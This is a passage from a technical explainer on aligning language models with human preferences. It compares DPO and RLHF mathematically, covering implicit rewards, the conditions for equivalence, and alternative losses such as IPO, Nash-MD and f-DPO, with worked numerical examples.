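r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so learning any one reward in the right class is enough.

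The theorem states that every class contains a reward of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] for some policy π, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward is in the same class. By the formula above, the new reward equals β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π* is the optimal policy for r.

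Each class has only one such member. Suppose two policies π and π′ gave equivalent implicit rewards. Then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) e^(f(x)/β) for every response y. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so e^(f(x)/β) must be 1, and the policies are identical. The unique member is the reward whose normalizer is exactly 1. In the example, this reward is −0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and −1.33 for C.

The choice of member depends on β and the reference policy. With β = 0.5, the implicit rewards at the optimum are −0.50, 0.50 and −1.50. The gaps are the same but the level has shifted, so the level of an implicit reward is a poor measure of how good a response is. Comparing implicit rewards across prompts is unreliable for the same reason.

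The theorem also assumes that the policy can take any form, but a real network can represent only some policies and therefore only some implicit rewards.

### The token-level reading

A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so its implicit reward is also a sum, with one log-ratio per token. The reward model scores only finished responses, so it is not obvious what the log-ratio of a token in the middle should be.

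Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, answer with a function q*, which they define from the end of the response backwards:

- If y_t is the last token, q*(y_t|x, y_<t) = r(x, y)
- Otherwise, q*(y_t|x, y_<t) = β log Σ_s π_ref(s|x, y_≤t) e^(q*(s|x, y_≤t)/β)

Here s runs over all possible next tokens, and y_≤t is the response up to and including y_t. For the optimal policy, each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is the change in q*:

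β log[π*(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)] = q*(y_t|x, y_<t) − q*(y_(t−1)|x, y_<(t−1))

For the first token, the earlier value is β log Z(x). When the log-ratios are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving r(x, y) − β log Z(x), as before.

The value q* is a forecast of the final reward, of the kind reinforcement learning researchers call a soft value. Expanding the recursion shows that it equals β times the logarithm of the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove the same relation for the implicit reward of any policy. They also show that the forecast lies between the continuations' average reward, which it approaches as β grows, and their highest reward, which it approaches as β shrinks.

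Suppose a response has two tokens. With the first, the reference policy starts either a joke or a plain answer, each with probability 0.5, and with the second it finishes it. A good joke has reward 2, a bad joke 0, and a plain answer always 1. Let β = 1. If the reference policy finishes half its jokes well, q* for starting a joke is log(0.5e^2 + 0.5e^0) = 1.43, against 1 for a plain answer, and the optimal policy starts a joke 61% of the time. If the reference policy finishes only a tenth of its jokes well, q* for starting a joke drops to 0.49, and the optimal policy starts one only 38% of the time.

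The rewards are the same in both cases, so a reward model would have to learn the same four scores. The correct first-token probabilities differ because they depend on what the reference policy tends to write next. Shi and colleagues conclude that a DPO policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model does, which may also mean that it needs more data. The final RLHF policy needs the same log-ratios, since the optimum is the same. But RLHF can find them by sampling and scoring responses, while DPO has to infer them from the preference pairs.

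Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO directly at the token level. They let each token have its own reward and find that β times the optimal log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in soft value. When two responses start from the same prompt, the prompt's soft value cancels, as Z(x) did. The equivalence classes of rewards are wider here, because moving reward from a later token to an earlier one, by an amount that depends only on the text so far, changes neither the preferences between full responses nor the optimal policy. Preference data therefore cannot determine how the reward is divided among tokens, though DPO's form of the reward fixes one division.

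A single example chosen by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggests that trained policies learn useful token-level values. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the TL;DR data, then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens containing the errors.

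In a larger test, Yuan and colleagues trained models on mathematics solutions labeled only as right or wrong, using DPO and other losses with the same implicit reward, and then scored each step of new solutions by its log-ratio. These scores picked out correct solutions better than Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations, and they required less than 1/38 of the training data. However, the models that scored solutions well did not get better at solving problems, so a policy can evidently encode a useful reward without writing better responses. The only model that improved at solving problems was the worst scorer, which was trained with a different loss called KTO.

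### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends on a policy only through the difference between the two log-ratios in each pair, so multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged.

An example adapted from Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, shows how much freedom this allows. The reference policy gives the chosen response probability 0.02 and the rejected response 0.01, β is 1, and people prefer the chosen response 10 times out of 11. The loss is lowest when the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this condition and make both responses more likely than under the reference policy. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00005 also satisfy it, but make both much less likely.

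The rest of the probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss on that pair does not depend on which ones. Suppose the data in the A, B, C example contain only comparisons of A and B. The optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. A policy that gives them 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90 has the same ratio of B to A, up to rounding, and therefore the same DPO loss, even though it writes C, the worst response, 90% of the time. The RL objective averages over all the responses a policy writes, so its value is 1.33 for the first policy and about −1.0 for the second.

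Comparing C with either of the other responses would remove the ambiguity, because the differences between log-ratios, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, determine the whole policy. For real text, however, a dataset can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and Guo and colleagues trace the problem to this limited coverage. Their version of the loss has one term that rewards responses people prefer and another that keeps the policy near the reference policy. If the comparisons cover every response, the second term is zero only when the two policies are identical. Standard DPO computes this term only on the labeled pairs, so the term does not restrain the policy's probabilities for other responses.

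How those probabilities change depends on how the network generalizes from its training pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise notes that two policies can improve equally on the loss during training while redistributing probability in very different ways. In practice, the probability of the chosen response often falls.

### Memory and sampling

The two routes also differ in what they must keep in memory and in how much text they generate:

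| | RLHF with PPO | RLHF with RLOO or GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Networks in policy training | Policy, reference policy, reward model, value function | Policy, reference policy, reward model | Policy, reference policy |
| Networks that change in policy training | Policy and value function | Policy | Policy |
| New responses during training | Yes | Yes, several per prompt | None |
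| Can use prompts without preference labels | Yes | Yes | No |

DPO can run with only one network in memory. The responses in its training data are fixed, so a program can compute their log probabilities under the reference policy once, store two numbers per pair, and unload the reference policy. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about 50%. In RLHF, a program cannot compute these log probabilities in advance because the policy generates the responses during training.

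Generating text is also slow. A model can process all the tokens of an existing response in parallel, but it has to write a new response one token at a time. Guo and colleagues estimate that sampling is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. DPO doesn't generate responses during training, although someone still had to generate the ones in the dataset.

The savings come with less control over the outcome. An RLHF program can measure the KL divergence on fresh samples and adjust β during training. In standard DPO, as Lambert points out, β and the dataset determine the intended distance from the reference policy in advance, and training includes no fresh samples that would show how far the policy has actually moved.

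## When the two objectives have the same solution

RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if five premises hold. The premises refer to a model class, which is the set of all functions a network can represent with some setting of its parameters.

1. People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward r*.
2. The compared pairs cover the possible responses to each prompt.
3. The reward model class contains the true reward, and the policy class contains the optimal policy π* for that reward. Alternatively, the two classes match each other.
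4. There are enough data to show how often people prefer each response in a pair.
5. Both trainings reach their optimum.

The argument also assumes that both methods use the same β and reference policy, and that this policy gives every response nonzero probability.

When people choose the first of two responses 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1 minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, this is also the true gap. RLHF's reward model and DPO's implicit reward both learn this gap if their model classes can represent it and training succeeds. If the compared pairs cover the responses, the gaps determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. RLHF then uses reinforcement learning to obtain π* from the reward. The policy trained with DPO is already π*, because no other policy has an implicit reward with those gaps.

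Coverage holds if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of responses to a prompt, even if people never compare some pairs directly. Reward gaps add up, so comparisons of A with B and of B with C also determine the gap between A and C.

Shi and colleagues prove the result for unlimited data and pairs sampled from the reference policy. Such pairs eventually include every response, so the coverage premise holds automatically. Shi and colleagues also point out that Rafailov and colleagues let the reward and the policy take a separate value for every response, so the third premise holds automatically too. No real training run satisfies all five premises exactly.

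### Three meanings of "equivalent"

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO have the same ideal optimum, π* | All five premises |
| They have the same solutions on a given finite dataset | Matched model classes, and training that reaches the optimum |
| They pass through the same policies during training | The same average update at every step |

RLHF and DPO can have the same solution on a finite dataset and both be wrong. Suppose people prefer B to A 73% of the time, but choose B only seven times in a sample of ten comparisons. Both methods would learn a reward gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85, when the true gap is about 1. The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time and with equally many comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Both methods then leave the reference policy unchanged.

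Shi and colleagues note that even when RLHF and DPO share a solution, they take different paths to it and converge at different rates. A simple policy that stores one adjustable score per response and converts the scores into probabilities illustrates one reason. A policy gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's current probability times its advantage, so the score of a response with a probability of one in a million hardly changes at first. A DPO step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's by the same amount, however improbable the two responses are. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, so the path affects the final policy.

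### RLHF as maximum likelihood

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two objectives are equivalent on finite datasets. They start by observing that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy adds none. RLHF therefore seems to be an unnecessarily indirect way to learn from those comparisons.

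They describe both methods as projections. Projecting a distribution onto a set means finding the member of the set with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. Their simplest version has no reference policy and sets β to 1. An entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x), and it is larger when the policy spreads its probability widely.

- Fitting the reward model is a forward KL projection of the preference data onto the reward class. It minimizes the divergence from the recorded choices to the choices that the reward model predicts.
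- Reinforcement learning is a reverse KL projection. The ideal policy for a reward r is e^(r(x, y))/Z(x), where Z(x) is again the normalizer, and training finds the policy π in the policy class with the smallest KL divergence from π to this ideal.
- Direct training is a single forward KL projection of the data onto the policy class, with log π(y|x) as the reward.

By the theorem, the two routes give the same policy if the reward class consists exactly of the functions log π(y|x) for the policies π in the policy class. In that case, both routes begin by minimizing the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. If direct training finds the policy π̂, the reward model is log π̂. The ideal policy for this reward is π̂, since its probabilities already sum to 1. The policy class contains π̂, so the reverse projection returns π̂ with zero divergence.

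The classes need to match only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding such a constant to the scores makes no difference. Requiring an exact match would exclude ordinary reward models, because the exponentials of their scores do not sum to 1.

A reference policy complicates the proof because DPO's implicit reward (at β = 1) becomes log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and the set of these functions generally differs from the set of functions log π(y|x). Swamy and colleagues therefore add a realizability assumption. They assume that the policy class contains both the policy that fits the data best among all possible policies when the loss includes the reference policy and the one that fits best when it doesn't. These two policies differ by a factor of π_ref, apart from normalization. The reward model's solution then equals the implicit reward of the DPO solution up to a constant, so reinforcement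 learning leads to the DPO policy.

Shi and colleagues drop this assumption and instead match the reward class directly to the implicit rewards, which is the alternative in the third premise. RLHF and DPO then achieve the same value of the RL objective even if neither class contains the true solution. If the classes neither match nor contain the true solution, either method can outperform the other.

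The theorems of Swamy and colleagues hold even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, and for any coverage and any number of comparisons. For simplicity, the proofs assume that each loss has a single minimizer. Without that assumption, either method may produce any policy that the other may produce. Suppose again that the data compare only A and B. A policy that writes C 90% of the time can have the lowest possible DPO loss. A reward model that scores C about 3 points above B fits the same data equally well, and reinforcement learning with it would produce the same bad policy. The theorems do not determine which solution each method finds.

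Another difficulty is that the realizability assumption fails on datasets with one label per pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority of preference datasets use a single rater or release only the aggregated choice. If the only label on a pair favors the first response, an unrestricted reward model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two rewards, and an unrestricted DPO policy can do so by making the rejected response less likely. The best fit gives the rejected response a probability of zero, which a language model can approach but never reach, so the outcome of either method depends on when training stops.

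Building the reward model from the same network as the policy makes the two classes similar, but not necessarily identical. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with such networks, training on new samples ranked by a reward model still beat offline DPO, so at least one condition of the theorem must fail in practice. Even when the classes match, the two solutions are not equally easy to compute. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only a logarithm, but finding the optimal policy for a given reward requires reinforcement learning.

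Swamy and colleagues also prove an equivalence between two methods other than RLHF and DPO. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats demonstrations as chosen responses and the policy's own samples as rejected ones. If its logistic loss is replaced with a linear one, its average update at every step equals that of supervised fine-tuning, because the gradient of log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

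### When the reference policy disagrees with people

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence needs a further premise: the optimal RLHF policy must make the preferred response in every pair more probable than the other one. Their argument uses a policy's log-gap on a pair:

δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

The log-gap is positive if the policy makes the preferred response more probable. With Δr for the true reward gap and δ_ref for the reference policy's log-gap, the formula for the optimal policy gives:

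δ_π* = δ_ref + Δr/β

If δ_ref is below −Δr/β, the optimal policy still favors the less preferred response. Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO then optimize fundamentally different objectives. In their account, RLHF settles at δ_π*, while DPO keeps increasing the log-gap without limit. They present the condition on δ_ref as necessary and sufficient for equivalence.

A pair with Δr = 1, β = 1 and δ_ref = −2 violates the condition. The RL optimum has a log-gap of −2 + 1 = −1. If the pair contains the only two possible responses, the reference policy gives the preferred one a probability of 12% and the optimal policy gives it 27%. Raising that probability to 50% would lower the RL objective from 0.19 to 0.07, because the KL penalty would increase by more than the reward.

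DPO's optimum depends on the labels. When the reward gap between two responses is 1, 27% of the labels in a large dataset favor the lower-reward response. The table gives the average DPO loss for such a dataset and for one in which every label favors the same response.

| Policy's log-gap | Loss if 73% of labels favor the preferred response | Loss if all labels favor it |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (reference policy) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
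| −1 (RL optimum) | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

With labels in their true proportions, DPO's loss is lowest at −1, which is exactly the RL optimum. Contrary to expectation, neither method trains the model to make the preferred response more probable than the other.

The proof of necessity fails because it counts only the labels that favor the preferred response. Yang and colleagues show that raising the log-gap above the RL optimum lowers the loss on those labels, but it also raises the loss on the opposite labels. In the example, moving the log-gap from −1 to 0 lowers the loss on 73% of the labels from 0.31 to 0.13 and raises it on the other 27% from 1.31 to 2.13, so the average loss rises. This step of the proof also doesn't depend on the sign of the log-gap, so if it were valid, it would rule out equivalence even for pairs that satisfy the condition.

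One-way labels push DPO's log-gap toward infinity, as the right-hand column suggests, but a reward model trained on the same labels also learns an ever larger gap, and the RLHF policy's log-gap grows with it. Yang and colleagues in effect compare DPO on one-way labels with RLHF on the true reward, so the difference comes from the data. In an appendix they acknowledge that the algebra behind DPO holds regardless of the log-gap's sign, and when they compare DPO with their own method, they give DPO the same optimum as RLHF.

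Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had described the same fact as a property of both methods. They use the same formula for the optimal log-gap but write the reward gap as log[α/(1 − α)], where α is the share of people who prefer y_w. A lower β can therefore reverse the reference policy's ranking. In the example, β = 0.25 would give a log-gap of −2 + 4 = 2 under both methods.

Disagreement between the reference policy and the labels is common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violated the condition. The reference policy's log-gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. Much of this spread may come from length. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that the preferred response is usually longer. If each token has a probability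 of about 0.6, 90 extra tokens lower a response's log probability by about 46. So a negative log-gap is weak evidence that the model tends to write worse answers.

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy makes the preferred response at least as probable as the other. They used validation data from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, to test two models trained with DPO and two trained with RLHF. Accuracy was 40–42%, or 53–54% after adjusting for length. By their formula, perfect training would have reached 93–99% without the length adjustment, taking the median over a range of values of β. If these estimates are right, the reference policy's ranking errors explain little of the shortfall. The estimates may be too high, though, because the formula gives infinite odds whenever all raters agree, and a few raters can easily agree by chance.

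Chen and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which rarely reversed the reference policy's rankings in their experiments. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It rose with the win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference policy.

### Vanishing gradients

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can stall before it corrects the reference policy's ranking. DPO's gradient weights each pair by σ(−β(δ_θ − δ_ref)), where δ_θ is the log-gap of the policy in training. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls below that as soon as δ_θ exceeds δ_ref, even while the policy still favors the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point.

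The slowdown is negligible when the reference policy gives the rejected response a slightly higher probability than the preferred one, and severe when the difference is large. With β = 0.1, a pair whose log-gap has risen to zero has a weight of 0.45 if δ_ref was −2, and 0.01 if δ_ref was −46.7.

Stopping at a negative log-gap is a fault only if the policy should move further. When labels come in their true proportions, the gradients from opposite labels cancel at the RL optimum, so the policy may have stopped because it converged. Yang and colleagues call the range between δ_ref and 0 the "undesirable solution space", but in the example above this range contains the RL optimum. With one label per pair, however, the loss keeps falling as the log-gap rises, and the shrinking weight does delay the reversal.

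### Constrained preference optimization

To make the preferred response more probable, Yang and colleagues add γ times the average log-gap on the preference pairs to the RL objective. From this they derive constrained preference optimization (CPO), whose loss subtracts a margin m for each pair:

L_CPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − m)], where m = γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The exact margin depends on the optimal policy's probabilities, which are unknown, so CPO uses the reference policy's probabilities. The optimal log-gap becomes δ_ref + (Δr + m)/β. In the example, a margin of 1.5 raises this gap from −1 to 0.5. CPO targets a different objective, so it does not restore equivalence with the original RL objective.

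The formula gives enormous margins when applied to whole responses. Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.25 in their main experiments, so a response with probability 10^−30 would have a margin above 10^29. Every pair would then have a gradient weight of 1, as in the unweighted loss that made Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerate. Yang and colleagues presumably used probabilities on another scale, such as per-token averages.

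Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback and compared CPO with DPO and other direct methods, including SimPO, which has no reference policy. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of user queries, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. CPO's 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's.

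The gap was larger when they deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the dataset, then trained with DPO or CPO on the rest. The last two columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Data used to worsen the reference policy | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
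| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A newer judge model scored these runs, so the DPO figures are not comparable with the earlier 25.1%. With the newer judge and the ordinary reference policy, CPO scored 34.0%, so its score also fell when the reference policy was worse. The experiments support adding a margin to DPO when the reference policy is poor. They include no RLHF run from the same reference policies, so they do not test whether DPO and RLHF have different optima.

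Another comparison casts doubt on the explanation for CPO's advantage. Yang and colleagues also tried replacing every negative δ_ref with zero before applying the DPO loss. This simpler correction removes the negative targets that they say cause DPO's failures, but it scored only 23.9%, about 10 points below CPO with the same judge. Most of CPO's advantage over this variant must come from some other effect of its margin.

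## Other preference models and the losses built on them

The first premise of the equivalence argument is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward. This premise fails when everyone picks the same response, because no finite reward gap gives a probability of 1. It also fails when preferences are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The alternative losses that researchers have proposed differ in how closely they relate to the RL objective.

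### When one response always wins

If a share p of people prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The gap is 1 at 73%, 4.6 at 99%, 13.8 at 99.9999% and infinite at 100%. The optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy by e^(gap/β), so an infinite gap reduces the losing response's probability to zero for any β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more consistent.

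A pair with one label always has a unanimous preference, and a pair with a few labels often does. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labels will all favor it 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO put all the probability on A at every β they tried.

RLHF shares the problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the policy closer to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. Their experiments used only toy problems, so this explanation remains a conjecture for language models.

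### ΨPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues propose a general objective, ΨPO. Let p(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′, and let μ be the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. ΨPO maximizes:

E[Ψ(p(y, y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π and y′ from μ

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The resulting objective is the RL objective with the average of Ψ(p(y, y′)) over y′ as the reward for y, so the optimal policy again has the Gibbs form.

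RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, Ψ(p(y, y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant. This Ψ is steep near 1, so raising a response's share of votes from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q. A response's reward is then its average win rate against responses drawn from μ. Rewards therefore differ by at most 1, so β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The table gives the optimal probability of the preferred response when there are only two responses and both the reference policy and μ give each a probability of 1/2.

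| Share preferring it | RLHF and DPO, β = 1 | RLHF and DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

To train on preference pairs, write h for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, which is the quantity that DPO multiplies by β. At the optimum, h equals the difference in win rates divided by β. The win rates are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for their difference, 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each pair counts once in each order, which gives h one target of 1/β and another of 0. The two squared errors combine into one, centered halfway between:

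L_IPO(θ) = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

At β = 0.1, the IPO target for h is 5. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss rises again once h passes 5. If 27% of the labels favor the other response, the h that minimizes the average IPO loss drops to 2.3.

In the example with three comparisons, the targets conflict because all three gaps are supposed to be 5, but gaps of 5 between A and B and between B and C would make the gap between A and C 10. The least-squares solution has gaps of 3.3 between A and B, 3.3 between B and C, and 6.7 between A and C. Starting from a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001. At β = 1, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

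With one label per pair, IPO trains the policy to raise the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected response's by the same amount, 1/(2β), however much the two differ in quality. Chen and colleagues note that if the reference policy favors the rejected response by more than this amount, the policy will still rank the pair wrongly even with perfect training. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities.

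IPO also differs less from fitting a Bradley-Terry reward than its derivation might suggest. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the data, even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by win rate, as IPO does, and the two methods differ only in the size of the gaps between responses.

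One of Azar and colleagues' own results conflicts with this. In a test with four responses, they report that DPO favored a response with an average win rate of 50%, while IPO favored one with 69%. With a uniform reference policy and equally frequent comparisons, DPO's exact optimum also favors the response with the 69% win rate, so the difference must come from the sampled data or the training run.

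### Ties

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with two existing statistical models that allow for ties. In one of them, the Rao-Kupper model, a response with a reward advantage of d wins with probability σ(d − α), loses with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise ties. With α = log 3, two equally good responses tie half the time.

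In translation and summarization experiments, adding near-ties to the data made ordinary DPO perform worse at the task. With the same pairs labeled as ties, the new losses avoided this drop and kept the policy closer to the reference policy. These losses still solve the RL objective exactly, because the formula for the implicit reward does not depend on how people choose between two responses.

### Cyclic preferences and mixed populations

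A population can have cyclic preferences even if every person in it is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three equally large groups rank three responses differently:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |

If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no set of rewards fits these shares. Each response would need a reward log 2, or 0.69, higher than the next, which would make A's reward higher than itself. If each pair is compared equally often, both RLHF and DPO give all three responses the same reward, as with the earlier cycle. The loss is then 0.69, while a model that treats each pair separately could reach 0.64.

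The fitted reward also depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. If half the responses are A and a quarter each are B and C, the average win rates are 50% for A, 46% for B and 54% for C. C gets the highest reward because it beats A, the most common response. Munos and colleagues prove that this kind of dependence occurs whenever the Bradley-Terry model fails.

Small changes in the population can also change the optimal policy's answer. If the groups make up 36%, 33% and 31% of people and comparisons are equally frequent, A has the highest fitted reward. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always answers A, although 64% of people prefer C to A. A slightly different mix of groups would make it always answer B or C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue against reward maximization, but a KL penalty reduces the effect considerably. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference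 policy, the optimal policy answers A about 58% of the time.

Some methods try to learn the groups instead. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. EM-DPO estimates several types of preference, and MinMax-DPO builds on it to choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the best result. Pairwise labels may not contain enough information to identify the groups. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Telling these cases apart requires more information, such as full rankings or several labels from the same person.

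### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. This model can represent cycles. With P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, the goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

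This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. With three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. With groups of 36%, 33% and 31%, it gives A 34% of the time, B 28% and C 38%. These probabilities change gradually as the group sizes change.

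If both players also pay a KL penalty, the equilibrium is unique and satisfies:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

This is IPO's optimal policy with π* replacing μ as the opponent. Training IPO on fresh samples from the current policy therefore amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) recounts.

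The algorithm Nash-MD finds the equilibrium step by step. With step size η, it first mixes the current policy with the reference policy, then raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture:

- m_t(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y|x)^(ηβ)
- π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ m_t(y|x) e^(η P(y ≻ m_t))

In many methods for solving games, only the average of all past policies converges, so using them would mean storing many copies of a language model. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest Nash-MD policy converges without averaging. Its KL distance from the equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 8,000 exact steps. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves faster, geometric convergence for a related update under an extra condition on the preferences.

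In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy 60% of the time, and pure self-play beat it 49% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the supervised model, which is IPO's objective when that model supplies the data, beat the supervised model 94% of the time but the RLHF policy only 15% of the time. One likely reason is that the win rate against a weak opponent soon approaches 1, which leaves little room to improve. Munos and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the methods, because they did not tune them carefully and the preference model and reward model may differ in quality.

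### Other divergences

The RL objective can also penalize distance from the reference policy in other ways. With u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), an f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a reward of β f′(u) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, as Z(x) did, leaving the f-DPO loss:

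L(θ) = −E[log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))]

| Divergence | f′(u), up to a constant | At u = 10 | At u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), which gives DPO | log u | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | −1/u | −0.1 | −10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.6 | −1.7 |

f-DPO is the exact solution of the RL objective with the new penalty, under the same premises as DPO. However, all three versions of f′ fall without limit as u approaches zero. If one response always wins, the loss still keeps falling as the other's probability shrinks, so none of these divergences fixes the problem that IPO addresses. χPO, another member of this family, targets poor coverage.

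The derivation works for many other scores. If a score rises with the response's probability and otherwise depends only on fixed quantities such as the response's length, integrating the score gives a penalty under which the score is the implicit reward. Requiring a loss to solve *some* RL problem is therefore a weak condition, much weaker than requiring it to solve the one with the usual KL penalty.

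### SimPO, ORPO and KTO

SimPO drops the reference policy. It scores a response by its average log probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin γ:

L_SimPO(θ) = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)]

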